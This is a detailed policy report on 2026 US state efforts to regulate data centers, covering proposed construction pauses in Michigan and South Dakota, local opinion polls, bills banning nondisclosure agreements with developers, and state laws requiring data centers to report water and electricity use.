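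The sponsors agreed on a pause but might have found it harder to agree on the rules to follow it. Wortz told Planet Detroit that she worried about farmland and about more wind, solar and battery projects in rural areas. Wegela wanted environmental protections and safeguards against job losses and worker surveillance caused by AI. Wortz was also willing to see data centers on former industrial land in cities such as Flint and Saginaw, according to WKAR's *Michigan House reps call for moratorium on data centers* (2026).

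The package needed the cooperation of House Speaker Matt Hall, a Republican, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat who had promoted the Saline Township project. States Newsroom's *Wortz spearheads bipartisan effort to halt data center construction in Michigan* (2026) quotes an earlier, general warning from Whitmer's spokesperson that any legislation preventing economic growth and job creation was "an automatic non-starter and would be vetoed." The spokesperson was not responding to these bills. Wegela told WKAR that he did not have high hopes for the package, and he blamed the influence of utilities and large technology companies.

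A few dozen data center opponents rallied in Lansing in June to revive the proposed moratorium. By then, leaders of both parties had signaled that they preferred regulation to even a short ban, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan lawmakers continue call for data center moratorium* (2026). Representative Joey Andrews, a Democrat, argued that the conditions attached to Michigan's tax breaks already protected household ratepayers and that a moratorium would "kick the can down the road." Senator Jim Runestad, a Republican, replied that a pause would push lawmakers to write good rules. Because the end date was fixed, each month of delay shortened the proposed pause and weakened his case. The pause would have lasted 13 months when Wortz introduced the package, but only nine by the end of June.

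### The objections and the replies

In South Dakota, local officials and industry representatives argued that counties and cities should decide for themselves whether to impose a pause. Howard's supporters replied that a pause would give local governments the time they needed to write zoning rules. Legislators were telling people to go to their county. But in Deuel County, where Applied Digital wanted to build, residents who asked for an ordinance told SDPB that county commissioners had put them off, expecting the company to stay away unless it got a state tax break.

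Some residents also distrusted their local government. Liz Tiger of Dakota Rural Action told South Dakota News Watch (2026) that at a January meeting, the Sioux Falls council voted on a data center rezoning, then voted again after people had left. She said this was why people who usually favor local control were turning to the state.

In CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium*, a University of Michigan survey of the state's local governments, 39% had their own data center moratorium and another 33% were considering one. Many local governments clearly did not need the state to act for them. But Brian Connolly, a law professor at the university, told Planet Detroit that small townships often cannot afford a planning consultant to write the rules. Even when a township refuses a project, the refusal may not last. Saline Township denied the rezoning for the Oracle and OpenAI project, the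 developer and landowners sued within days, and the township settled and let the project proceed.

Opponents also argued that a pause would mean giving up revenue and jobs. In Deuel County, whose population has fallen by about half since 1930, Representative Kent Roe expected the Applied Digital project to bring at least $5.2 million a year in property tax and about 200 permanent jobs. Tiger replied that the local gain can be smaller than it looks, because South Dakota cut state funding to areas that earned income from wind farms. The county sheriff, who took no side, told SDPB that money is great but doesn't supply staff. He worried about 1,200 to 1,800 construction workers in an area with a volunteer ambulance service.

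These sums matter only if the project would otherwise be built, and developers warned that they would go to another state. Connolly thought that willing communities could lose a project even with a one-year pause, because developers move fast. Wortz answered that the pause was temporary and that communities could still choose data centers afterward. Events in South Dakota soon showed that the warning was credible, and that tax rules alone could be enough to drive a developer away. Applied Digital's representative had told legislators that without a tax exemption "we're just not coming," according to the Rapid City Post's *Data center restrictions earn lawmaker endorsement as fight continues over tax incentives* (2026). After legislators rejected both a 50-year exemption and a larger rebate, the company's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said that the Deuel County project was unlikely to go ahead.

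In an interview with SDPB, Cummins also described AI as the greatest arms race in the country's history and said that China, which has added far more electricity generation, would not slow down. Supporters of data centers raised foreign competition during the legislative session too. Sponsors of the state bills seldom answered this argument directly. Wegela came closest, saying in June that not everyone believes the AI future is "as inevitable as people are telling us." The argument about foreign competition is stronger in Virginia, where the northern part of the state has 35% of the world's hyperscale data centers, than in South Dakota, which had none and where a year's delay would have made little difference to national computing capacity.

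### Polls on data centers near home

MultiState, citing a poll it did not name, suggested that local pauses succeeded where state bills did not because most people have no strong objection to data centers in general but would oppose one within three miles of their home. A Politico and Public First survey that used the same distance found less opposition, even in July. *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that 53% of Kamala Harris voters were opposed, compared with 33% of Donald Trump voters.

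Gallup (2026) found much stronger opposition. From 2 to 18 March, it asked 1,000 adults by telephone whether they would favor or oppose building a data center "in your area" to support AI technology in the country. Seventy-one percent were opposed and 27% were in favor, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. Strong opponents made up 48% of all respondents. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area. In a follow-up survey described in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% tax revenue.

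Later polls varied widely. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported on a poll by the advisory firm Milltown in which slightly more people supported a nearby data center than opposed one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adult citizens and found that opposition had risen 12 points in four months. In September, Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reported on a survey in which data centers were the least favored of ten kinds of development.

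| Poll | Date in 2026 | Location in the question | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | In your area | 71% | 27% |
| Milltown, in Axios | June | Near their home | 34% | 38% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | Near their home | 61% | — |
| Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, in Route Fifty | September | In their community | 46% | 26% |

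These differences are probably explained more by the share of people who took no side, which was 3% in Gallup's poll and 28% in both Milltown's and Public First's. Gallup's question also mentioned AI, which may have affected the answers. Distance does not explain the differences, since Gallup's "area" is the vaguest location and drew the most opposition.

Opposing a nearby data center is also different from supporting a statewide pause, which few pollsters asked about. Milltown did, and found 49% in favor of a moratorium on new construction and 16% against. Progress Michigan, an advocacy group, found 60% support for a pause in the respondent's own community, but it described the pause in its question as time to prepare policies "to protect people and the environment." In another question in the same poll, the group told respondents that Saline Township residents had blocked a data center,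 although that project went ahead.

When the first bills came up, lawmakers had seen little sign of this opinion. In February, a Detroit Regional Chamber poll found that nearly two-thirds of Michigan voters had no position on data centers, while a quarter opposed them and 5% supported them (Eggert 2026, *Voters Are Chilly Toward Data Centers, Poll Shows*). Among Virginians polled by Christopher Newport University in January, 63% favored site assessments covering water, power and farming, and 81% favored noise studies near homes and schools. Legislators could require both without a pause.

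### The federal proposals of March

On 4 March, several large data center developers signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House's urging, promising to pay the full cost of the new power generation their facilities need. This addressed the sponsors' main complaint, but MultiState notes that the pledge is not legally enforceable and did not appear to slow state bills. Twenty-seven states were considering legislation on very large electricity customers, and most of these bills had similar aims but would be legally binding. South Dakota's SB 135 is broader than the pledge because it covers all the costs a data center causes, including those it leaves behind. President Trump's July 2025 order to speed up data center construction did not override state permits, zoning or utility rules, so states remained free to impose a pause.

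Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced their national pause bill on 25 March, the day after Rhoden signed SB 135. The bill and the pledge both came too late to influence the South Dakota and Virginia committees. A national pause would remove the objection that developers could move their projects to another state, which state sponsors could not fully answer. It would also make the argument about China harder to dismiss, because the delay would affect computing capacity nationwide.

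## Bills against secret agreements with developers

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills in 2026 to stop state agencies and local governments from signing nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) about data centers. The bills would burden developers less than a pause, and members of both parties sponsored them, but they fared little better than the pause bills. By 21 August only Delaware's had passed a legislature, according to Amy Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026), published by the regulatory news service MLex.

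### What officials agree to keep secret

Elected officials, staff and outside consultants may sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) promising to keep a project's details secret. Developers often want these agreements while they are still comparing sites. Local governments in Minnesota have agreed to withhold the owner's name, the expected water and power use, and even the existence of the NDA, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Bipartisan bill banning local officials from signing NDAs moving through Legislature*. Some companies that ask for NDAs are also seeking local tax breaks, so the subsidy under negotiation can stay secret too.

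Some companies also negotiate through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. Meta used two of these shell companies in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch reported. In Shreveport, Louisiana, residents first heard about a $12 billion Amazon investment when the governor announced it, according to Noël's article *The Secret Data Center Buildout*. By then, local officials had been under NDAs for months, and the plans included selling the data centers up to 5 million gallons of water a day. Noël wrote the article for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants states to ban such NDAs.

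Minnesota Senator Steve Drazkowski, a Republican, told the Reformer that local officials often feel they have to sign nondisclosure agreements. In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), David Cuillier, who directs the Brechner Freedom of Information Project at the University of Florida, attributed this to bargaining power. "Information is power," Cuillier said, and developers control it to gain an advantage. When a developer talks to several counties, only the developer knows what all of them have offered.

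### NDAs and public records laws

Every state has a public records law that lets people request government documents, and a city normally cannot override that law by signing a contract. In Hermantown, Minnesota, a nondisclosure agreement stopped the city from discussing Google's proposed 1.8 million-square-foot data center until someone filed a request under the state's Data Practices Act and the information became public. But residents have to know enough to ask, and an agency can refuse if the law exempts the document.

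The most important exemption here covers trade secrets, which are business information whose release would help competitors. A company can argue that its water or power needs reveal the size and design of its facility. If the agency agrees, the figures stay secret whether or not anyone signed an NDA.

In 2025, Google paid $14 million for 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia, for a data center, and in September the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply the site. When the Roanoke Rambler, a local news outlet, asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out how much water it would supply, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The Rambler challenged the redactions.

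Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, met similar refusals when requesting water and electricity records from Virginia localities. Bonds took two counties to court over them, according to the Virginia Coalition for Open Government's *Eric Bonds* (2026).

### How common the agreements are

In the most systematic count, Bonds and Viktor Newby, a student, filed public records requests with all the Virginia localities that had a data center or a proposal for one. They reported in April 2025 that 25 of 31 had at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

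The project began in the Fredericksburg area, where Newby and another student, Victoria Gallaway, obtained copies of NDAs from the city and five counties. King George County was "largely unresponsive," according to FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. Because the researchers relied on local governments to search their own files, they were more likely to miss agreements than to overcount them. Their 81% figure is for localities, so it does not mean that NDAs covered 81% of Virginia's data centers. The Virginia Coalition for Open Government gives a higher figure, 31 of 35 localities. The university gives 25 of 31, as does the AI Now Institute's *NDAs*, which cites the original article.

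Wisconsin's figure is less certain. In January 2026, Wisconsin Watch reported that local leaders had signed NDAs before at least four major data center projects went ahead. In February, Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) combined that finding with its own count of seven major projects underway, worth more than $57 billion, and reported that NDAs had covered four of the seven.

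The counts of four municipalities and seven projects may not match. Tom's Hardware's *Wisconsin towns reportedly signed secret NDAs for billion-dollar data center deals* lists the four municipalities as Beaver Dam, Menomonie, Kenosha and Janesville. Menomonie's council later blocked its $1.6 billion project, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *The Data Center Reckoning Is Coming to Your State*, so that project may not be one of the seven. Wisconsin Public Radio also lists the village of DeForest as having an NDA, but Wisconsin Watch found that DeForest had none for its data center. It is therefore safer to say that at least four projects involved NDAs.

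A ban on nondisclosure agreements would not have stopped officials in DeForest, Wisconsin, from withholding information about a proposed data center from residents. Wisconsin Watch reported that the village president made misleading comments about how long officials had known of the proposal.

Through public records requests, the Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations found that elected officials in Louisiana had signed at least 54 NDAs, according to Michigan Public. NDAs are also common in other kinds of economic development. Bonds told FXBG Advance that they are a much greater concern for a project that could use as much energy as a whole county or town than for a warehouse.

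### Pine Island, Minnesota

Pine Island, a city of nearly 4,000 people near Rochester, became a leading example for Minnesota legislators. Google plans a large data center there that could form part of Project Skyway, a 482-acre industrial development. Discussions began in late 2023, but residents did not learn of the data center until September 2025. The city approved it in January 2026.

Aubree Derksen, a Pine Island resident, told a House committee in March that residents had four months to consider a project that the city and the developer had known about for more than two years. The Minnesota Legislature's *Nondisclosure agreements could become no-nos for municipalities*, a report on the hearing, describes Pine Island's lack of transparency but mentions an NDA only in Hermantown. In a third city, Farmington, the public learned of a data center only when the developer's application reached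 the city council.

### The objection about land prices

Nobody spoke against the Minnesota bill at that hearing, but Jonathan Cotter of the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce objected in writing, partly because companies might have to reveal trade secrets. He argued more specifically that a developer often has to buy several neighboring parcels, and that the owners can raise their prices once they know a large company wants the land. The extra cost, he wrote, could end a project that would have brought jobs and tax revenue.

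In Wisconsin, the state's Data Center Coalition and its main business lobby, Wisconsin Manufacturers and Commerce, registered their opposition to a similar bill. They told Wisconsin Watch that nondisclosure agreements are important in the early stages of a proposal.

The sponsors mostly replied that the public has a right to take part. Representative Emma Greenman, the Minnesota bill's Democratic sponsor, said the question was whether "the public should be involved in that decision," whatever people thought of data centers. Wisconsin Senator André Jacque, a Republican, said that refusing to discuss a supposedly great opportunity is "not a development strategy. It's a gag order." His Republican co-sponsor, Representative Clint Moses, contrasted data centers with manufacturers in the district that had received tax incentives but also brought hundreds or thousands of jobs.

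Cotter's point about land still stands, but it justifies secrecy only until the developer has bought its site or secured an option to buy it. In Botetourt County, Google already owned the land, so the land price was probably not the reason for withholding the water figures. A higher price also benefits the local people who sell, and the community loses only if the developer drops the project. Microsoft has pledged to stop requiring NDAs with local governments, according to Noël, which suggests that at least one large company thinks it can find sites without them.

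### What the bills would have changed

Most sponsors wanted to ban the agreements. Others would have limited how long a project could stay secret or required certain facts to be public before a final hearing.

| Measure | Main provision | Projects covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware SB 312 | Ban on NDAs | Data centers of at least 100 MW | Passed 24 June; signature unconfirmed |
| Florida SB 484, Senate version | Ban on NDAs, with fines | Data centers | House removed the ban |
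| Florida SB 484, final version | 12-month limit on confidentiality | Data centers | Signed 7 May |
| Michigan bills | Ban on NDAs | Economic development projects | Not passed by 21 August |
| Minnesota HF 4077, SF 4379 | Ban on NDAs; disclosure of existing ones | Projects using local money or borrowing | Passed committees; not enacted |
| Minnesota SF 4296 | Facts made public before a hearing | Data centers | Not enacted |
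| Pennsylvania bill | Ban on NDAs | Data centers | Not passed by 21 August |
| Utah SB 318 | Ban on certain NDAs | Prospective data centers | Died in Senate Rules Committee |
| Wisconsin bills | Ban on NDAs, with trade secret protection | Data centers | Not passed |

Greenman's bill, HF 4077, would have barred cities, counties, school districts, port authorities and other local bodies from signing NDAs with private parties. It would also have made them disclose any they had already signed. The House elections and government operations committee approved it by voice vote on 11 March, and two Senate committees approved the companion, SF 4379. The legislature adjourned in May without enacting it.

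The League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* lists the House bill as HF 4007. This is almost certainly a misprint for HF 4077, which has the same sponsor, committee, hearing date and Senate companion.

The League and the state's county association had met with Greenman to discuss unintended effects, and at the hearing the committee narrowed the bill to projects financed at least partly with local money or borrowing. Minnesota's main subsidy for data centers is a state tax break, which the Reformer reports will cost more than $100 million a year. Under the narrowed bill, a city could apparently still have signed an NDA for a project that received the state tax break but no local financing.

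The Wisconsin sponsors made a different concession. Jacque said their bill would still let officials withhold details that qualify as trade secrets. That made it harder to argue that the bill would expose companies to competitors, but it allowed for disputes like the one in Botetourt County. The sponsors introduced the bill late in the session, and it did not pass. On 20 February, when the legislature was planning to adjourn by the end of the month, Moses and Jacque were already talking about attaching their ban to another bill.

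Pennsylvania's bill would have added the ban to the state's Right-to-Know Law. It would have barred agencies from signing a data center agreement that "requires confidentiality, nondisclosure or otherwise restricts the agency" from informing the public, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Bills would prohibit secrecy in data center agreements* (2026). The bill went to the House or Senate energy committee in April.

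Michigan's bills concerned NDAs in economic development generally. Without waiting for them, the trustees of Big Rapids Township, in the west of the state, adopted a policy that forbids employees and elected officials to sign NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports such bans. The policy protects only the township's own residents, and a developer can still seek an NDA with officials in a neighboring township.

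In Utah, Senator Nate Blouin's SB 318, *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026), would have prohibited certain agreements with prospective data centers. Blouin introduced it on 23 February. According to the advocacy group Better Utah Institute, the bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee when the session ended, so it never reached a committee that could hold a hearing on its substance. Wyoming lawmakers quickly rejected a much broader bill, according to the Brechner project.

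Maryland's SB 853 would have made utilities subject to the state's Public Information Act, according to testimony submitted to the Maryland General Assembly. The other bills mostly did not address records held by utilities, which may have better figures on a data center's electricity use than local officials do. SB 853 would also have banned NDAs for local governments, the state commerce department and legislators. It had not passed by August either.

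### Time limits and required facts

Pima County, Arizona, which includes Tucson, set an earlier time limit on NDAs. Amazon Web Services and the developer Beale Infrastructure had negotiated a $3.6 billion project in the Tucson area under NDAs for nearly two years, Noël reports. County policy now requires a 90-day "sunshine period" before any county body votes on a project. All NDAs expire when the period begins, and the county must disclose every detail of the deal.

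This rule addresses much of the business groups' objection, because a developer can still compare sites and secure land in private. It would have given Pine Island's residents more information but not more time, since they learned of the data center four months before the city approved it. In March, two months after the approval, many still knew little about the details.

Oklahoma took a similar approach to timing in HB 2992, a law on electricity costs that Governor Kevin Stitt signed on 11 May. A company planning a facility that adds at least 75 MW of demand must notify neighboring landowners, county commissioners and the state's utility regulator within 60 days of acquiring land, according to Debtwire's *State-level data center acts 2026* (2026). The notice comes after the purchase, so it should not raise the price of that parcel, although it could raise the price of any others the company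 still needs. Because the duty falls on the company, an NDA with the county would not prevent the notice.

Minnesota's SF 4296, from Democratic Senator Erin Maye Quade, would have specified what information had to be public before the final hearing on a data center. Such a list might include the items in Noël's recommendations to states: the identity of the developer and the eventual operator, the number and size of the buildings, water and energy needs, proposed subsidies, and noise and light pollution. A disclosure requirement can work where a ban on NDAs does not, because officials may stay quiet without having signed anything, as they did in DeForest. The deadline also matters, since facts released just before the final hearing may come too late to change the project.

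### How Florida lost its ban

Florida came close to enacting a ban. The version of SB 484 that reached the Senate floor barred state and local agencies from signing agreements that would keep them from disclosing information about a potential data center, and declared such agreements void. A violation could bring a fine of up to $1,000, according to the Florida Association of Counties' *Data Center Transparency and Utility Cost Protections* (2026). Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican who had called for strict regulation of the industry, supported more transparency. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 26 February.

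The Florida House replaced the bill's entire text on 11 March and left out the ban. It passed its version 92–16, and the Senate accepted it 31–6 two days later (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/SB 484*, 2026). *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Florida Politics report that House members rewrote the bill after conversations with the White House, which favored the expansion of AI. The Senate agreed at the end of the session, when insisting on the ban could have caused the whole bill to fail. DeSantis signed the law on 7 May.

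The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) shortens the time that data center plans can stay confidential. Under an existing Florida statute, a company can ask an economic development agency in writing to keep its plans confidential for 12 months, and the agency can extend this by up to another 12. The act removes the extension for data centers, limiting them to 12 months. Sexton is correct that the law lets data centers keep their plans quiet for a year, but the existing statute already allowed this.

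This time limit is much weaker than Pima County's because it is counted from the company's request rather than back from a vote, so a county could approve a project before the year is over. The law also still allows officials to sign NDAs. The Miami Herald reported that Senator Bryan Avila, the Republican sponsor, promised to return to the issue in the next session and said there were "potential constitutional questions" about how the agreements fit with Florida's guarantee of access to public records.

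Other parts of the law will make some information public anyway. A data center with an expected peak demand of at least 50 MW must describe all its water sources and uses if it applies for a permit to take 100,000 gallons a day or more. Officials must hold a hearing before approving a water permit for a data center of that size. But a facility that buys its water from a public system, as most do, probably does not need such a permit.

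SB 484 also required each investor-owned electric utility to propose, by 1 October 2026, terms that make customers of at least 50 MW pay the full cost of serving them. A customer cannot split one site into smaller connections to avoid the rules. Utilities may not knowingly serve a customer of this size if a government on Florida's list of "foreign countries of concern" owns it, or if it is based in one of those countries. Local governments keep their zoning authority. A state office must commission a study of large data centers, including their effects on tax revenue, water and public health, and submit it to the governor and legislative leaders by 1 July 2027.

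### Delaware's ban

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would prohibit state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing nondisclosure agreements that restrict public access to information about existing or potential data centers that use, or could use, at least 100 MW. Any such agreement would be "void and unenforceable," the broadcaster WBOC reported, quoting the bill. A developer therefore could not sue a county for breaking one.

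Lawmakers introduced the bill on 11 May, the Senate passed it 20–0 on 11 June, and the House passed it 37–3 on 24 June, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026).

It is unconfirmed whether Governor Matt Meyer signed SB 312. The bill does not appear in the Delaware Governor's Office's *Legislative Advisories #45* (2026), which lists laws signed up to 6 July, or in *Legislative Advisories #57* (2026), which covers 2 and 3 September. The gap in chapter numbers between the two lists leaves room for 123 other measures, so the bill's absence does not show that Meyer rejected it.

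Miller's finding that only Delaware's measure had cleared a legislature holds only for bills that ban NDAs. Florida's law does not contradict it, because the final version of SB 484 contains no such ban. But Miller's article refers more broadly to a "data center transparency measure," which would also describe Utah's law on reporting water use, signed in March.

Even if it is in force, Delaware's ban is narrow. It would not apply to a 60 MW data center unless the center could expand to 100 MW. For larger projects, it prohibits agreements that prevent officials from answering questions, but it does not require developers to give officials water or power figures.

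## Laws on reporting water and electricity use

Unlike NDA bans, reporting laws require the operator of a data center, or a utility that serves it, to tell a public body how much water or electricity the facility uses. Legislators were more willing to pass these laws than pauses or NDA bans. Utah, Virginia, Nebraska, Arizona and California each enacted at least one in 2026. The requirements vary widely, and only Utah's law clearly requires the state to publish figures for each data center.

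### Utah's HB 76

The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (2026), HB 76, applies to data centers that have at least 10,000 square feet of buildings and withdraw at least 75 acre-feet of water a year (about 24.4 million gallons, or 67,000 gallons a day). That amount of water is a little over half of what the median facility in Cooley and Shimabuku's figures withdrew.

A data center has to meet both tests. *State Legislative Approaches to Data Centers*, a June summary of western laws by the Western States Water Council, joins the tests with "or," which would cover almost every data center of any size. Under the actual text, even a very large data center falls outside the law if its cooling system recirculates water and needs little new supply.

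Utah's HB 76 does not define "withdrawal," but the term probably includes water bought from a public system, because the law also requires operators to tell the local water provider how much they expect to use. Under Virginia's water rules, a customer who buys water from a public system does not make a withdrawal. If Utah used the word that way, HB 76 would not cover most data centers.

The earliest duty falls on the city or county, which must notify the state's Division of Water Rights, its Division of Water Quality and the relevant water provider before approving a land use application for a new large data center. The notice does not have to include any figures.

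Utah's law requires a data center operator to report its expected water use between 90 and 360 days before construction begins. The operator must tell the water provider in writing how much water it expects to use, so that the provider can determine whether the location is suitable. It must also send the Division of Water Rights a report with the location, the estimated annual withdrawal, any plans to treat discharged water or change its temperature, and any plans to reuse or replace water. Because the deadline runs from the start of construction, a city council could approve the project before anyone has seen the estimate. Unlike South Dakota's SB 135, Utah's law does not require the provider to decide in writing whether the supply is sufficient. It also gives the provider no new power to refuse.

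After the data center opens, the operator must report by 1 July each year on the previous calendar year. The report covers actual water withdrawals, efforts to save water, efforts to protect the public and the environment from polluted water, and anything else the division requires by rule.

By 1 September the division must publish each data center's withdrawal figures on its website, "not in the aggregate." Press reports in March had described a version under which the state would publish only aggregated figures.

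The same deadline applies to the estimates that operators file before construction, and it covers those filed in the previous calendar year. An estimate filed in January 2027 may therefore stay unpublished until September 2028, when construction could have been under way for 17 months. The division can publish it sooner, but HB 76 does not guarantee that residents will see the figure before a local vote.

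An operator can keep most of the other information confidential, including its discharge and reuse plans and its water-saving efforts, if it makes a formal claim of business confidentiality under the state's records law. The division then publishes only anonymized county totals, although the total for a county with a single large data center cannot be anonymous. The withdrawal figure does not qualify for this protection. If Utah's rule had applied in Botetourt County, Virginia, the state would have published Google's yearly water use regardless of what the local water authority had blacked out of its contracts.

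Utah's HB 76 exempts an operator from filing an annual report if the state engineer, who heads the state's water rights agency, already requires it to report water data by rule under another statute. The exemption applies even if that other report omits some of the information HB 76 requires. The duty to publish figures by facility covers only reports filed under HB 76. The exemption could weaken annual reporting, depending on how many data centers the state engineer puts under other rules.

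If an operator files no report or an incomplete one, the division must notify it. An operator that still fails to comply faces a fine of up to $100 a day, or $36,500 a year.

Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill in late March. Debtwire gives the date as 23 March and the Division of Water Rights as 26 March.

### Sites already under construction

*Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*, the Utah Division of Water Rights' guide for operators, states that large data centers are exempt if they were operating or had begun construction before 1 July 2026. The bill's enrolled text supports only the exemption for centers already operating. It defines a new large data center as one that "begins operations on or after July 1, 2026," regardless of when construction began.

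Suppose a developer broke ground in January 2026 and opens the data center in March 2027. The duty to file a report 90 days before construction did not yet exist. But the data center is new under the law, so the operator should have to file annual reports once it opens. The division may define "construction activity" by rule, but the term affects only the duties that come before construction.

The difference could affect a large share of the state's industry. Utah has 48 operating data centers with more than 920 MW of capacity, according to the Utah House of Representatives, and seven projects under construction should add about 2,600 MW. Some of the seven may use too little water to qualify, and some may have started after 1 July. Even so, the division's reading could exempt projects with more capacity than all of Utah's existing data centers combined. The division also enforces the law,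 so its reading will probably prevail in practice unless the legislature or a court corrects it.

### Utah's electricity bill

HB 76 does not cover electricity. Representative Rosalba Dominguez tried to cover it with HB 585, the Utah Legislature's *Data Center Amendments* (2026), introduced in February. The bill would have applied to new and existing data centers with a peak demand of at least 10 MW.

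Starting in 2027, the bill would have required operators to report their expected peak demand, annual consumption and power sources to the local electric utility at least 90 days before construction, and the actual figures each year after opening. Operators that generated their own power would also have had to name the type of plant and the fuel. This last requirement could have been the most useful part of the bill, because about 1,700 of the 2,600 MW under construction will run wholly or partly outside the public grid.

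The utility would have combined the figures from individual data centers before sending them to the state's Public Service Commission, which would have reported the totals and its analysis to a legislative committee. The public would not have seen any one data center's figures. According to its summary, the bill includes enforcement mechanisms, but its text contains no penalty or other means of enforcement.

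HB 585 apparently did not become law. It is missing from the House's account of data center laws passed in the last two sessions and from Debtwire's list of acts signed by 14 June, though neither is an official record of the bill's outcome.

### What other states ask for, and who sees it

| Measure | Data centers covered | Main figures | Who receives them | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 76 | New, with 75 acre-feet a year and 10,000 square feet | Annual water withdrawal | State; public, by facility | Signed in March |
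| Utah HB 585 | 10 MW | Peak and annual electricity use | Utility; state gets totals | Apparently failed |
| Virginia HB 496, SB 553 | Those with a state air permit | Monthly or quarterly water deliveries | State, from water suppliers | Signed 13 April |
| Virginia HB 153, SB 94 | New sites needing local approval | Noise; water if the locality asks | Local government | Signed 13 April |
| Nebraska LB 1010 | 10 MW, new and existing | Annual electricity and water use; subsidies | State department and legislative committee | Signed in April |
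| Arizona HB 2756 | New, very large electricity customers | Number of connections requested and completed | State regulator or utility's own board | Signed 4 June |
| California AB 1577 | 10 MW | Energy and operating data | State Energy Commission | Signed 21 September |
| California AB 2619 | Those seeking or renewing a business license or permit | Estimated and actual water use | Water supplier, city or county | Signed 21 September |
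| Washington HB 2515 | 20 MW | Water and electricity use | State | Passed House; failed in Senate |
| Colorado SB 26-102 | More than 30 MW of new demand | Annual electricity use; annual and peak-day water use | State, for publication | Died in committee |

**Virginia.** Delegate Elizabeth Guzman's HB 496 began as a much stronger bill. According to LegiList's *HB 496* (2026), the original version would have required developers to disclose a data center's average daily, maximum daily and maximum annual water use before a locality approved the project. It would also have stopped developers from using NDAs or redacted water contracts to avoid disclosure.

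The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 496* (2026) and its Senate companion, SB 553, require water suppliers to report how much water they deliver to data centers. A conference committee of both chambers wrote the final text in March. Anyone who withdraws more than 10,000 gallons a day for purposes other than crop irrigation already had to file an annual report with the state, but suppliers did not have to report where the water went. From 1 January 2027, their reports must show monthly deliveries to data centers with a state air permit, with separate figures for drinking water and reclaimed water, which is mostly treated wastewater.

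Suppliers complained about the work involved. Steve Yob, a Henrico County official who sits on the State Water Control Board, said the county reads its meters over eight weeks and so has no monthly figures, according to WHRO's *New regulations beef up data centers' required water use reporting in Virginia* (2026). Andrea Wortzel, a lawyer for a group of water users, said many utilities would have to sort their records by hand. The law already lets suppliers report by quarter if they have no monthly data, and requires them to separate household, commercial and industrial use only if their billing systems can do so.

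Information about individual data centers remains protected as a trade secret, WHRO reported. But some water suppliers may serve only one data center with an air permit, and a supplier's total for data centers would then be that facility's water use. Residents may not see that figure, because the law does not require the state to publish each supplier's data. Anything the state does publish must list reclaimed and drinking water separately.

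The budget that Virginia legislators passed in June also calls for an annual report on data centers' contracted electricity demand, water use and backup generator permits. The report combines data from across the state, and the first edition is due to lawmakers on 1 October.

Virginia's other measure, HB 153 and its companion SB 94, concerns planned data centers. Before a rezoning or special permit, the developer must study the noise that would reach homes and schools within 500 feet. The locality may also ask for a study of the effects on groundwater and surface water but does not have to, according to Debtwire. The rules exempt expansions of up to 100 MW at sites that already have approval.

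**Nebraska.** The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1010* (2026) requires data centers to report more facts than any other enacted law. By 30 September each year, the owner or operator of a data center with a peak demand of at least 10 MW must report its name, owners, developers, address, size, water use, electricity demand, energy-saving measures, renewable energy commitments and expected service life. It must also report its sales tax exemptions and payments from two state incentive programs. No other measure in the table requires data centers to report subsidies.

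In *Data Centers in Nebraska* (2026), Bold Nebraska, an advocacy group that supported the law, calls these reports "public disclosures." The law requires operators to send them to the Department of Water, Energy, and Environment and to the legislature's Natural Resources Committee, but it does not require either to publish them. The drafters did require publication two subsections later, where public power suppliers must post the annual energy use of each cryptocurrency mine on their websites. A resident who wants the same information about a data center may have to file a records request, which could be denied if an exemption applies.

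State Senator Terrell McKinney, who helped write the provisions, said the public had been demanding electricity and water figures and "couldn't get" them. The provisions give officials access to these figures. Senators took most of the data center provisions from an earlier bill, LB 1111, and passed LB 1010 by 49 votes to 0 on 10 April, according to Unicameral Update's *Battery storage framework, large load regulations approved*. Debtwire dates the governor's signature to 14 April, while BillSponsor's *Nebraska Legislature Bill 1010* (2026) dates it to 17 April. The law took effect on 17 July, which made the first reports due at the end of September.

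LB 1010 also addresses inflated forecasts of electricity demand. A customer requesting a connection of more than 20 MW must tell the utility whether it is making a similar request elsewhere that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. This can help utilities avoid planning a power plant for a project that may go to another state. Utilities cannot share this information, so the rule does not inform the public.

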